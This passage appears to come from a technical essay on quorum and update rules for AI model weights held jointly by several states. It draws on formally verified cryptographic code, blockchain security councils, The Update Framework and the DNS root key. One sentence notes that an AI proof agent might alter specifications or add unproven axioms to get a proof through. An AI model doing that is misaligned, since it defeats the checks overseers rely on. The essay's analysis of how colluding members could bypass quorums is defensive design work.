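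Recent work suggests that this is becoming practical. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Microsoft uses in Windows. Programmers write the code as usual in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate it into Lean, where AI agents write most of the proofs.

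The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust, including code already in use, where it found minor flaws. The proofs run to about 125,000 lines, but nobody has to read them because Lean checks them. People do have to read the core specifications, which state what the code should do, but these take up only about 2,800 lines. Verifying one part of an encryption algorithm originally took about six months, but an AI agent can now specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review.

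A weight-control system needs some of these components. Ho and colleagues verified experimental versions of the ML-DSA signature algorithm and of SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256. They did not verify a voting rule, but the program that counts FlexHEG signatures is short and much simpler than ML-DSA, so proving that it counts correctly should be feasible with the same tools.

### What a proof leaves to trust

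Software can be proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong. Suppose the specification required "at least five valid signatures" instead of signatures from five different members. Software that let one member sign five times would satisfy it, and Lean would accept the proof. Members therefore have to read the specification carefully, and again whenever it changes. They also have to read the list of axioms, the assumptions Lean accepts without proof. An agent that couldn't complete a proof might change the specification or add the result as an axiom. Ho and colleagues do not let their agents edit specifications, axioms or the code during this stage without human approval.

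A proof also covers only what its statement mentions. Software could satisfy both statements above and still copy the weights to a disk after five members have properly agreed to use them. Members could add a statement about where the decrypted weights may go, but they would still have to read the parts of an update that no statement covers.

Members also have to trust the tools, which Ho and colleagues list as the Rust compiler, the two translation tools, Lean's kernel and two proof methods that run as compiled code. An error in any of them could make a false guarantee look valid to all seven members, so some members should check the proofs with an independently written kernel. The proof is about the source code, so members also need a reproducible build to show that the program they install was built from that code.

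The proofs don't cover the hardware. Ho and colleagues wrote models of the processor instructions from the manufacturers' manuals and tested many of them on real chips, but a chip could still behave differently. The proofs also don't rule out side channels, which are leaks through effects such as how long a calculation takes, so software could count approvals correctly and still reveal the key to the weights. SymCrypt's developers look for such leaks with separate tests, which give weaker assurance than a proof.

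Aeneas also cannot yet handle Rust programs that use concurrency, in which several parts run at once, and a server that handles many requests would probably need it. The best approach for now is to put the vote counting and key release in a small, separate program and require a proof for every change to it. Members would have to review the surrounding software by other means, and the hardware should prevent that software from accessing the key.

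## Does an update need the same quorum as the policy it implements?

Any update that could change how the machines count votes, or what they do with the decrypted weights, needs at least as many signatures as the policy requires for using the weights. Otherwise a smaller group could approve an update that lets it use the weights without the required signatures. A lower number is safe only for changes that can't affect the release of the weights, and it is hard to be sure which changes qualify.

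### The easiest route to the weights

Suppose five of seven members must consent to any use of the weights, but three can approve a software update. Three members who want the weights can sign an update that lowers the requirement to three, install it, and then make an ordinary request. If the threshold is stored in a settings file that any one member may sign, a single member can lower it to one and make the request alone.

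| Route to the weights | Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request under the policy | 5 | 3 |
| Software update | 3 | 5 |
| Settings file | 1 | 7 |

A group large enough for any one of these routes can obtain the weights, so the system's real quorum is the smallest number in the middle column, which is one. Members who want to keep the weights locked must block every route, so they need the largest number in the last column, which is all seven. Raising the policy's quorum to six consents would change neither number.

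A route can also have several steps. Suppose the settings file contains only the quorum for software updates, and one member can change it. That member could lower the quorum from three to one and then install new code alone. If changing the settings took two signatures, two members could lower the quorum to two and then install new code together. The same people can sign every step, so a route needs only as many members as its most demanding step. Members therefore have to trace everything that can change the vote check, then everything that can change those things, and so on. Some routes need no member's signature, such as firmware that only the chip's manufacturer signs.

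Arbitrum One, a large blockchain network, had two approval thresholds for updates until 2024, and the lower one undermined the higher. Its token holders, who together form the Arbitrum DAO, can vote to change its software, and so can the 12-person Security Council they elect. According to Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), nine council members could install an update at once, while seven could install one after a delay of about two weeks. The faster route was meant to let nine members stop a bad update approved by seven. But once seven of the 12 had agreed, only five were left to object, so the real threshold was seven. Token holders raised it to nine, by 188.6 million votes to about 77,000.

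The council has since used its power over updates to override a basic rule of the network, that only the holder of an address's secret key can move the money there. In April 2026, a thief who had robbed a service called KelpDAO held about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, at an Arbitrum address. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (April 2026), the council moved the ether without the thief's key by installing code that could send transactions in someone else's name, using it once and restoring the original code, all in a single operation. In October it used the same method to freeze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB linked to the Binance theft, according to *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

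Both actions were meant to recover stolen property, but the same nine signatures could have moved an honest user's money. The altered code also existed only for a moment, so comparing the program before and after would have shown no difference. Members of a weight-control system would need a permanent log of every version a machine had run, however briefly. They would also have less chance of undoing a mistake, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights, whereas token holders can vote to return frozen money.

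CCF, the framework for consortium computing, can have the same weakness. One of its sample constitutions lets some members act as operators, who can add machines and approve new versions of the code. The constitution can forbid operators to add or remove members or to complete a recovery, but Microsoft warns that a code update could let them bypass those restrictions. If a consortium lets one operator approve updates alone, that operator could get around its voting rules without another member's signature. Microsoft says that work on a remedy is in progress.

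### The case for a lower quorum

Microsoft also describes the opposite arrangement, in which the operators are not members and have no power over the code. This keeps them out of the group that everyone has to trust, but they can't apply a security patch until the members vote, even if a flaw is discovered on a Friday evening.

Most updates are routine, and a government that has to review every one may take weeks over each. Suppose that each of seven members has an 80% chance of signing an urgent fix within a week, and separately a 10% chance of being compromised, meaning that it would knowingly or unknowingly sign a harmful update. If the members are independent, the chances are as follows:

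| Signatures required (of 7) | Chance that enough members are compromised | Chance that an urgent fix passes within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 39 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 370 | 97% |
| 5 | 1 in 5,700 | 85% |
| 6 | 1 in 156,000 | 58% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 21% |

Requiring five signatures instead of three makes a harmful update about 146 times less likely, but lowers the chance of a prompt fix by 14 percentage points. Requiring six lowers that chance by another 27 points. These figures are illustrative, and allied governments are not independent, so the true risk of collusion is higher than the middle column suggests.

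The right balance depends on how likely the code is to contain bugs and how likely the people in charge are to be compromised. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a guide from a group that rates rollups, makes this point about rollups, whose designers choose between trusting their code and trusting a council that can override it. In a new weight-control system, bugs and compromise could both be likely.

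A demanding quorum does not have to be slow, however. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's council must sign an emergency fix. In May 2026 the council signed and installed one within 40 minutes of its being ready, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (May 2026). The whole process took about 66 hours from the first warning, nearly all of it spent on review and preparation. The signers are individuals who approve changes that Arbitrum's contributors have prepared. Governments that compile and review the code themselves would take longer, but they could keep a reviewer on call with authority to sign.

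### Lower quorums for settings and isolated code

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole FlexHEG system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a settings file as long as each value stayed within a specified range.

Letting four members choose a setting's value within a permitted range is safe only if every value in that range is safe. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and one setting limits how much data may leave the data centre each day. Smuggling out the weights would take 1,000 days at 1 gigabyte a day, but only ten days at 100. If four members can choose any value from 1 to 100, the other three have to assume that the limit is 100. Combinations of permitted values must also be safe. If the limit applies to each machine, and another setting controls the number of machines, four members could raise both.

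These settings should never include the number of consents required or the list of members' keys. If four members could set the policy's quorum anywhere from four to six, they could lower it to four and release the weights. Changes to the code that checks the ranges must also require the full quorum, or the smaller majority could remove the limits.

Members could use the machine-checked proofs from the previous section to approve a range of values for each setting. The proof would treat the settings as unknowns and show that, for every permitted combination of values, the key stays locked without five valid consents. A smaller group could then choose among those values without a new proof. A setting that the proof didn't cover would need the full quorum, however technical it looked. In October 2025, Arbitrum's council changed one number in a configuration to fix a flaw that could have made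 the network's computers disagree about the state of the blockchain (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025).

Members could also separate the code that can reach the keys or the weights from the code that cannot, and require fewer signatures to update the latter. In a sample CCF constitution from Microsoft, for example, operators can add and remove machines without a majority vote. A new machine still receives no secrets unless it runs approved code, so this power is much narrower than the power to approve code. An operator could still put a machine somewhere convenient for a physical attack, or remove so many machines that the service stopped.

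Software components that look separate in a diagram may not be isolated in practice. The XZ back door, for example, reached login software through a compression library. Hardware barriers between components can prevent that kind of access, but they would not have helped Bybit, where a website that held no keys misled the signers. Updates to any program that shows members what they are signing therefore need the full quorum, even if the program runs on a separate computer.

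Code can also do harm by preventing repairs. In May 2026, Arbitrum's council fixed a flaw that would have let anyone send a message stopping token holders' software updates from taking effect until the council intervened, though the flaw gave nobody access to money. In a weight-control system, a component that can be updated with a low quorum must not be able to block updates to the rest.

The software that runs the model would benefit most from a low quorum, because engineers often update it to make the model faster or cheaper to run. But this software handles the decrypted weights, so it can copy them. Members could accept fewer signatures for it only if a separate chip under the full quorum controlled everything that left the machine. Until such chips exist, members would have to treat changes to this software like changes to the vote counter. The lower quorum would then cover little more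 than billing, scheduling and similar programs.

### Approval by a few, with a delay and a veto

Members could instead let a few of them approve an update, subject to a delay during which the others can cancel it. For example, three of seven members could approve an update, which would take effect after two weeks unless enough members objected. The safety of this arrangement depends on how many objections are needed to cancel an update.

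| Objections needed to cancel | Members who must sign or stay silent for a harmful update to pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |

If v objections cancel an update, it passes when it has the three required signatures and at least n−v+1 of the n members either sign it or do nothing. To match a policy that needs five of seven members, three objections must therefore be enough to cancel. If cancelling took five, three members could pass an update over the objections of the other four, which was the fault in Arbitrum's old arrangement.

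A high threshold for a veto makes the system easier to attack, which is the reverse of its effect on approvals. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives an example from OP Mainnet, another rollup. The foundation behind it could switch off public checking of the network's results, after which ten of 13 council members had to act together to reverse a false result. The foundation could therefore have bribed four members to do nothing, waited seven days and stolen all the funds. If all 13 had been required to act, one bribe would have been enough.

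The same arithmetic applies to ENS, a naming system on Ethereum, whose security council can only cancel proposals that are waiting to take effect. Cancelling a proposal currently requires four of the eight council members to agree. In 2026 ENS DAO proposed a successor council with the same single power but a threshold of five. This would make it harder for the council to cancel proposals without good reason, but a harmful proposal would survive if four members stayed silent, instead of five.

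A veto also needs a delay to be useful. Microsoft's sample constitutions for CCF include one that rejects a proposal as soon as any member votes against it, but accepts it once more than half have voted in favour. CCF counts the votes each time one arrives, so in a group of seven, four members could agree in advance, vote within the same minute, and pass the proposal before the other three had time to read and veto it. The rule works if a proposal can't be accepted until the delay period is over.

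Even with a delay, a member whose network is down counts as consenting, whereas under ordinary signing its silence would withhold approval. Three plotters would need only two of the other members to be offline, and they could choose a national holiday or attack the others' communications. To guard against this, the machines could wait for six members to sign confirmations that they had received the update, so that at least three confirmations came from outside the plot. This requires more members to take part than collecting five signatures does, but confirming receipt takes much less work than reviewing code.

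One member could be allowed to delay an update but not to stop it. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals from a rollup by one or two weeks to give the others time to act. L2BEAT accepts emergency pauses by people outside the council if each pause expires and they have to wait before using another. In a weight-control system, any one member could ask for two more weeks to examine a suspicious change, and three could cancel it. The members should limit the total delay for each update, because seven members taking turns could otherwise delay it for 14 weeks.

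Delaying security fixes is risky because all the members can read a proposed fix, and an expert can often work out from it what was wrong with the old version. If the fix then has to wait two weeks, any member that wants to steal the weights has that long to exploit the flaw. Security fixes therefore need a faster route, but under the minimum rule that route must require at least five signatures if it can install new code.

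### Thresholds and delays in blockchain upgrades

Blockchain networks have the most practical experience with these arrangements. L2BEAT sorts rollups into three stages by how much users have to trust the people who run them. The table lists the requirements from L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, and Arbitrum's current rules from Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* and L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*.

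| Kind of upgrade | Approval needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, emergency | 9 of 12 council members | None |
| Arbitrum, routine, by the council | 9 of 12 council members | About 17 days |
| Arbitrum, by token holders | More votes for than against, and a minimum turnout | At least 42 days, including the vote |
| Stage 1, by a council | 75% of at least 8 members | None |
| Stage 1, by anyone else | No set number | At least 7 days for users to leave |
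| Stage 2 | No set number | At least 30 days for users to leave, except for bugs detected on the blockchain |

Arbitrum's 17 days consist of an eight-day wait on its own network, just over six days for a message to reach Ethereum, and three more days there. The emergency council can cancel the update during the last three days. Token holders lengthened the first wait from three days to eight, partly to give the council more time to stop a malicious proposal, according to Goverland, a vote-tracking service.

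Many networks have weaker protection. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) found that instant upgrades were common, and IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, reports the paper's figure as 86% of 129 networks. The paper recommends a delay of at least 30 days for any non-emergency change that affects how the network checks transactions or lets users withdraw.

A seven-member system would need six signatures to meet L2BEAT's 75% threshold, since five of seven is only 71%, and it would be one short of the eight-member minimum. These numbers come from experience with theft and software bugs, not with rival governments, so they are a starting point at best. L2BEAT's rule that several keys controlled by one organisation count as one member is more directly useful, because it would stop a state from gaining votes by giving keys to its agencies.

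Two other rules limit the influence of any one participant. Four members can block a decision that needs nine of 12 approvals, so Arbitrum's constitution says that no more than three council members should come from the same organisation. Base, a rollup run by Coinbase, follows a rule that enough council members to block an upgrade must come from outside Coinbase, according to Base's *Security Council*. If an update to the weight-control system needs five of seven signatures, the country that hosts most of the machines could approve it with four allies, despite objections from the other two members. An equivalent rule for weights would require enough members from outside the host and its closest allies to block an update.

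The delays are harder to copy, because their main purpose is to let users leave. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) points out that an upgrade could change all of a rollup's other protections, so users must be able to withdraw their money first. A member of a weight-control system has nothing to withdraw. It could shut down the machines on its own territory, but copies elsewhere would still be exposed to the update. The delay is therefore useful only if enough members can cancel the update or press the others to do so.

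### Who decides which rule applies?

If different updates need different quorums, whoever classifies an update can choose how many signatures it needs. Three members who couldn't get five signatures for a change to the vote counter might present it as routine maintenance, which needs only three.

Arbitrum leaves much of the work of checking a proposal's category to the voters. Token holders must label each proposal they make with its category, and any software change belongs in the stricter one. The constitution recommends that voters reject a mislabeled proposal. This works only if they notice the error, and a majority that wants the proposal to pass has little reason to object.

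The council decides what counts as an emergency. The constitution limits instant updates to a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that threatens the network. In the KelpDAO case, the council was responding to stolen money rather than a fault in Arbitrum's code. Most people who replied to the announcement approved, but several asked who had defined the emergency, and one asked what would prevent the council from using the power again in less clear circumstances. The council used the power again six months later. It must publish a report after each emergency action, but that report would come too late to stop a leak of weights.

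Machines can do some of the classification. Each program and settings file in a weight-control system could have its own slot, with a fixed quorum for anything installed there. A file for the vote counter's slot would then need five signatures, whatever its label. CCF similarly sets separate thresholds for different kinds of action. A proposal could hide one dangerous action among ten harmless ones, so a bundle should need the highest quorum that any of its parts would need. In Microsoft's sample, for example, members with a special power to appoint operators can use it only if every action in the proposal is one they are allowed to take alone.

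Deciding which code belongs in which category requires the full quorum, because that decision sets the quorum for everything else. If members disagree about a component, it should go in the stricter category. The next section covers changes to the quorums themselves.

A machine can detect a few kinds of failure, but it cannot determine from a file whether there is an emergency. L2BEAT's highest stage allows instant upgrades only for bugs that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. A weight-control system could run two independently written vote counters and treat any difference between their counts as an emergency. This would miss most flaws, including any that left the two counts the same.

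A better approach is to limit what emergency powers can do, so that their use matters less. A small group could be allowed to stop the release of weights or disable a feature, but not to install new code. In October 2026, Arbitrum's council blocked new programs that use a component called Stylus because of fears of attacks by AI, but existing programs kept working (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*). Its fix in May likewise blocked only the one message that could have exploited the flaw, leaving the full repair for a later upgrade.

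Arbitrum's council made both changes with its general power to install anything. A weight-control system could instead have built-in switches for the restrictions, which three members could turn on but only five could turn off. This would give three members little new power, since they can already prevent any release by refusing consent. The restrictions could safely stay on until five members sign the repair, because locking the weights does not damage them, whereas locking a payment network keeps users from money they need. However, the members would have to do without the model in the meantime.

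### Should an update need more signatures than a use?

Updates should arguably also be harder to approve than uses. When five members consent to a use, the model runs inside protected hardware, under whatever safeguards the software applies. An update approved by five members can remove those safeguards and export the weights. The five would then no longer need anyone's consent, and the other two would have permanently lost their share of control.

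Under the minimum rule, the number of members who must collude therefore depends on the harm. If the software never allows the weights to leave the hardware, five consents are enough to use the model but not to copy it. Copying requires an update, so it depends only on the update quorum. Raising that quorum to six would protect any two members against copying by the other five, even if the quorum for ordinary use stayed at five.

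The drawback is that two members could then block every update, including repairs. A member secretly exploiting a flaw would need only one ally to keep it open, compared with two under a quorum of five. The higher quorum therefore protects better against a harmful new version but less well against faults in the current one. It makes most sense once the software has been in use for some time, and when members can stop the machines while they argue about a repair.

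### Unanimity or a supermajority?

Taken to its limit, this argument would require every member's signature. In an appendix on global rules for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie describe a basic design in which a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. The main alternative they discuss is a system that requires only k of n votes, where some states may have more votes than others.

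Aarne and Petrie argue that unanimity prevents abuse. A supermajority could pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip or AI model that one state mainly used, or could pressure a leading state to share its technology. No technical test can establish that a rule is neutral. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, whatever the formal voting system. Smaller states might have little reason to join an agreement that major powers controlled, but they could act together as a single approver.

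The drawbacks of requiring unanimity grow with the number of approvers. Negotiations take longer, and a new restriction passes only if the government least worried about the risk accepts it. In a weight-control system, this favours whatever software is already running. The same veto that lets a cautious member stop an update from loosening the safeguards also lets a reckless member stop one from tightening them.

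Aarne and Petrie also describe a more dangerous case, in which one state secretly finds a way to break the protections on a large number of chips, then refuses to sign the update that would repair them. It would be the only state not bound by the rules, and could use its veto to stay that way. They think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. If the weights were jointly held, the state could keep copying each new model the members trained. A supermajority rule would let the other members install the repair without that state's signature.

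Supermajority voting might appeal to states that don't know whether they will end up in the majority or the minority. Each would give up its own veto in return for protection against everyone else's. That bargain is attractive to a middle-sized state. It is much less attractive to a state that expects to lead in AI, because that state can guess which side it will be on.

A state that wants to be able to block new rules alone needs n−k+1 votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the quorum. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, which is one too few. With seven votes and a quorum of five, a state with two votes can't block an update, because the other five votes are enough to pass it. It needs three. Under the two-thirds rule in Forethought's draft treaty, blocking takes 34 of 100 votes, and the United States would have 52.

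A mixed rule could give major powers a veto without giving one to every member. For example, an update might need five of seven signatures, including those of two named rivals. Either rival could then block it alone, while the other five members could block it only if three of them refused. But a rival could also use its veto to stop the fix for a flaw it had learned to exploit.

The members could reduce that danger by limiting the veto to updates that change what the software is supposed to do. An update with a machine-checked proof that it still meets the existing specification, as described in the previous section, would need any five signatures. A change to the specification would need five signatures, including those of both rivals. Neither rival could then veto a repair that followed rules it had already accepted. The compromise depends on how complete the specification is. If it doesn't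 restrict where the decrypted weights may go, five members could approve an update that exports them by presenting it as a repair, and neither rival could veto it.

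## Who can change the signers and the quorum?

A group that can change the list of signers, or the quorum k, controls every later update. In most designs, both are ordinary data. The program that counts FlexHEG signatures reads the public keys and the quorum from a table, and it would still run with three keys and a quorum of one. To change either the list or the quorum, a group needs only a new file that meets the current approval rule.

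Petrie and Aarne's design goals allow an update to change the rules for accepting later updates. A guarantee processor could therefore start with a quorum of five of seven signers and later accept an update that changes it to four of six. It could not distinguish a reform from a takeover, because both would have five valid signatures.

Members of a CCF consortium can likewise vote to replace their constitution, and the old constitution's rules determine whether the vote passes. Under the default majority rule, four of seven members could install a constitution that lets one of them make every later decision alone. An early version of CCF required unanimity for changes to the governance rules. A consortium that wants a higher threshold for such changes should set it at the start, because any four members who later object could block it.

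### How The Update Framework replaces its root keys

The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, sets out an exact procedure for changing signers. A "root file" lists the authorised public keys and the number of signatures required for each role, such as approving software. One of these roles is signing the root file itself, so the current file lists the keys and quorum needed to approve its replacement.

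Every machine starts with a trusted copy of the root file. Suppose it has version 12. It updates the file as follows:

1. Look for version 13.
2. Check that enough holders of version 12's root keys have signed it to meet version 12's quorum.
3. Check that the signatures also meet version 13's quorum, counting only keys on version 13's list. A signer who is on both lists counts towards both quorums.
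4. Confirm that the new file's number is exactly 13, save the file, and look for version 14.
5. When there are no more files, check the expiry date of the last one. If it has expired, stop the update and report that somebody may be hiding a newer file.

Step 2 stops outsiders from installing their own list. Without step 3, five members could accidentally hand control to a list with mistyped keys, and nobody could then sign a correction.

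If only the quorum changes, the new file needs as many signatures as the larger of the old and new quorums. Lowering the quorum from five to four takes five signatures, and raising it from five to six takes six. Five members who have just passed a controversial rule therefore cannot protect it by raising the quorum to six unless a sixth member agrees.

Because root files must be numbered consecutively, a machine that has been off for two years has to fetch every one it missed. It can then confirm that each group of signers approved the next. The rule also stops a thief with enough stolen keys from issuing a file with the highest possible number, which would leave no higher number for a correction.

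In the FlexHEG program, one public key could count twice under two names. The Update Framework prevents this by using a hash of each key as its identifier.

If thieves steal fewer keys than the quorum, the members can replace the stolen keys through the normal procedure. Thieves who steal a full quorum of root keys can appoint their own signers. The members would then have to deliver a new root file by some other route. According to the specification, safe recovery is "nearly impossible" at that point because the thieves have probably taken over the machines already.

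### A lost key, an expulsion and a new member

Suppose members A to G use this procedure with a quorum of five for everything. The table shows what version 13 would need in five situations.

| Change | New rule | Signatures needed on version 13 | Members needed to block later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G replaces a lost key | 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| G leaves and k stays the same | 5 of 6 | 5 | 2 |
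| G leaves and k falls | 4 of 6 | 5 | 3 |
| H joins and k stays the same | 5 of 8 | 5 | 4 |
| H joins and k rises | 6 of 8 | 6, at least 5 of them from old members | 3 |

If a fire destroys G's signing device, any five of the other members can sign a file that gives G a new key. Their signatures meet the quorum under both the old list and the new one, so the file could pass even if G had never received the new key. The members should therefore also require a signature made with G's new key, to prove that the key works.

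Until then, any two of the remaining six members can block a decision. A second lost key would leave exactly five working keys, and a third would leave four, too few to ever approve anything again, including a new list. Three refusals would also block every decision, but negotiation can reverse a refusal and can't restore a lost key. If someone has stolen G's key instead, the thief and four dishonest members can approve an update on any machine that still has the old list.

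Expelling G would make it easier either to block a decision or to approve one. If the others keep the quorum at five, any two of the six remaining members can block a decision, instead of three. If they lower it to four, blocking still takes three members, but approval takes only four instead of five.

G may also refuse to pass version 13 to machines on its territory, and those machines would then keep counting G's signature. The expiry date limits how long this can last, but only if the machines also stop releasing the weights when their root file expires.

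Repeated expulsions are dangerous if the treaty states the quorum as a fraction. Under a two-thirds rule, five of seven members can expel the other two. Four of the remaining five can then expel the fifth, and three of those four can expel another. That leaves three members with a quorum of two, so two states can control weights that once required five consents, without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum of five signatures prevents this because, after the first two expulsions, every change would need the consent of all five remaining members, including any member the others wanted to expel.

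If a new member, H, joins and the quorum stays at five, blocking a decision takes four members instead of three. Two groups of five might also share only two members, so opposing camps could more easily approve contradictory requests. Raising the quorum to six avoids both problems. Version 13 would then need a sixth signature, which H could supply to prove that its key works.

### The DNS root key

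The root signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has custodians from many countries. The system's operators sign its records to prevent forgery, and the chain of signatures starts with this single key. Resolvers, the computers that look up addresses for users, must know the key's public half in advance.

IANA manages the root of the DNS. Its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 custodians from 17 countries, including China, Sri Lanka, the United States and Zimbabwe. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure facilities, and the other seven hold shares of a recovery key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a facility's seven officers to take part in activating the root key. Five of the seven share holders can rebuild the key that protects the backups.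 No custodian may be affiliated with ICANN, the non-profit organisation responsible for IANA, or with the two companies that help run the root.

Since 2010, 17 of the 21 custodian positions have changed hands, while the root key has changed twice. Resolvers use only one public key, so they don't need an update when a custodian retires. The April 2024 agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* included replacing two share holders and reissuing the share holders' cards.

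Each share holder also has to prove once a year that they still have their share. Members of a weight-control system could use the same test to discover that one key is lost before three are.

However, the operator controls the quorum, rather than the custodians. Its security staff keep the list of custodians, and its policy committee approves changes to the document that sets the quorum. Staff can also act without the officers in an emergency. If too few officers can attend before the current signatures expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the safe deposit boxes that hold the necessary materials. The officers' smartcards all have the same published PIN, so the PIN adds no protection once the boxes are open.

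Keeping DNS, the internet's directory, working is a good reason for such an exception. For jointly held weights, the same exception would let whoever runs the building bypass the quorum. Both DNS facilities are in the United States, and a state that hosted a weight-control system under similar rules could drill open the boxes and copy the weights.

### How the root key changed in October 2026

The old DNS root key signs a set of keys that includes the new one, and resolvers with automatic updates must keep receiving the new key for at least 30 days before they trust it. According to the rule quoted in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), the wait ensures that a resolver receives at least two validly signed sets containing the key. It also gives the legitimate holders time to notice a key that a thief has introduced.

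IANA created the newest root key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data on this had adopted the key. It took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

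The change came five years later than planned. According to slides from NOG.fi, IANA missed its 2021 date because the custodians could not travel during the pandemic. IANA then created a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life. The first change of root key was also delayed, by a year, to 2018. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) attributes that delay to confusing signals in the root server system.

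IANA now hopes to change the DNSSEC root key every three years. Under the plan in *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, it will publish each new key about two years in advance, so the new key can take over early if necessary. A weight-control system would have far fewer machines to update, but its members would also depend on travel and ageing equipment. They could prepare by approving a standby key for each member, which the machines would ignore until a quorum activated it.

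### Which quorum would members leave alone?

Members who have a procedure for changing the quorum may not want to use it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies this question. In its model, a constitution consists of *k*, the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision, and *a*, the number needed to change *k*. The pair (*k*, *a*) is self-stable if, for every alternative to *k*, fewer than *a* members prefer the alternative. If a single rule is used for both purposes, *a* equals *k* and the same condition applies.

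Voters in the model don't know what future proposals will contain, but they know how likely they are to favour change. Those who expect to want change prefer a lower quorum than those who expect to defend the status quo.

Suppose seven states use the pair (5, 5), meaning that five votes are needed to approve an update and five to change that quorum. If five of the states would rather have a quorum of four, they can lower it, so the pair is not self-stable. Under (5, 6), they would be one vote short of changing it.

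Sometimes no single number works for both purposes. Suppose four members' favourite quorum is three, the other three members' favourite is four, and everyone prefers quorums closer to their favourite:

- If the quorum is five, six or seven, all seven members vote to lower it.
- If it is four, the four members who want three can lower it.
- If it is three, the three members who want four can raise it again.
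- If it is one or two, all seven members want to raise it.

The quorum would keep switching between three and four. A separate amendment rule ends the cycle. Under (4, 5), for example, an update needs four votes and an amendment needs five, so the four members who want a lower quorum cannot change it without a fifth vote. Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has at least one self-stable pair, although many groups have no self-stable single rule.

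For security, *a* must be at least as high as *k*, as with any update that affects the vote count. Self-stability is a reason to set *a* above *k*, for example by requiring five consents to use the weights and six to change that number. The Update Framework supports this directly, with a quorum of five for approving software and six for changing the root file.

The higher quorum works only if it also applies to changes in the code that reads the root file. Otherwise, five members could install a version that ignores the file.

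Admitting a new member can also make a stable rule unstable. Suppose four of seven members want to lower a quorum of five, under the pair (5, 5). They are one vote short, but if an eighth member joins who agrees with them and the quorum stays at five, they have the votes. Admitting a member should therefore require as many signatures as changing k.

A self-stable rule can still be a bad one. If changing k takes all seven votes, a bad quorum is self-stable as long as one member prefers it to each alternative. The model leaves out bribery, threats and stolen keys, which are serious risks for a group of states.

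### Can members bind their successors?

States may hesitate to join if a later group of members could rewrite the rules. The founders could try to prevent such changes by making some code permanent, restricting future amendments, or allowing amendments in only one direction.

**Unchangeable code.** The members could put the vote counter and the quorum of five in memory that nobody can rewrite. Nobody could then lower the quorum to one, even if every government agreed or an attacker had stolen every key. But nobody could repair a flaw in the counter either. If the list of keys were permanent too, members could never replace lost keys or move to new signature algorithms.

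Moving the weights to new machines would escape a serious flaw in the old code only if the decryption key could move too. If the old code can send the key to a successor, whoever approves the successor can effectively update the system. If it can't, the weights are stuck on the old hardware. Keeping shares of the key elsewhere would create a way around the code, as CCF's recovery shares do.

A compromise is to make permanent only the short program that checks a new root file against the old one. The members could still replace keys and change the quorum. A machine-checked proof would make a flaw in such a small program less likely, but a mistake in the program's specification would be permanent.

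Article V of the US Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Legal scholars dispute whether one amendment could repeal that protection and a second could then change the Senate. Software has no courts to settle such a question. If five members can delete a rule that keeps the quorum at five or more, they can lower the quorum with two updates instead of one.

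The rule therefore has to restrict changes to itself. For example, it could require six signatures and a 90-day wait to lower the quorum or change the rule. Unlike permanent code, this leaves a way to fix mistakes. But any two members could block a repair to the protected part, so that part should be as small as possible.

Such a rule could also have an end date. Article V of the US Constitution barred amendments on the import of enslaved people until 1808. The members of a weight-control system could similarly fix the quorum for two years while they learned to work together. They would be stuck with a mistake for at most two years. The machines would need a clock that no operator could move forward, and Petrie and Aarne already list accurate timekeeping among FlexHEG's design goals.

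Under a ratchet that only loosens, members can remove restrictions but never add any, so new rules must allow every request the old rules allowed. A state that joins knows no later majority can impose new limits on its use of the model. This would address Aarne and Petrie's worry that a supermajority might pass rules that mainly burden one state.

The drawback is that members cannot respond to what they learn later. If they discovered that the model could help people make biological weapons, they could not restrict its use. If they lowered the quorum from five to four and regretted it, they could not raise it again.

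The ratchet could block repairs. Suppose a flaw in version 20 lets one member's signature count five times. Version 21 fixes the flaw, so it refuses requests that version 20 would have accepted. A machine that compared how the two versions behave would reject the repair as a new restriction. The members could avoid this by applying the ratchet to the written specification, which always required five different signers. But then they could never correct a specification that was itself too permissive.

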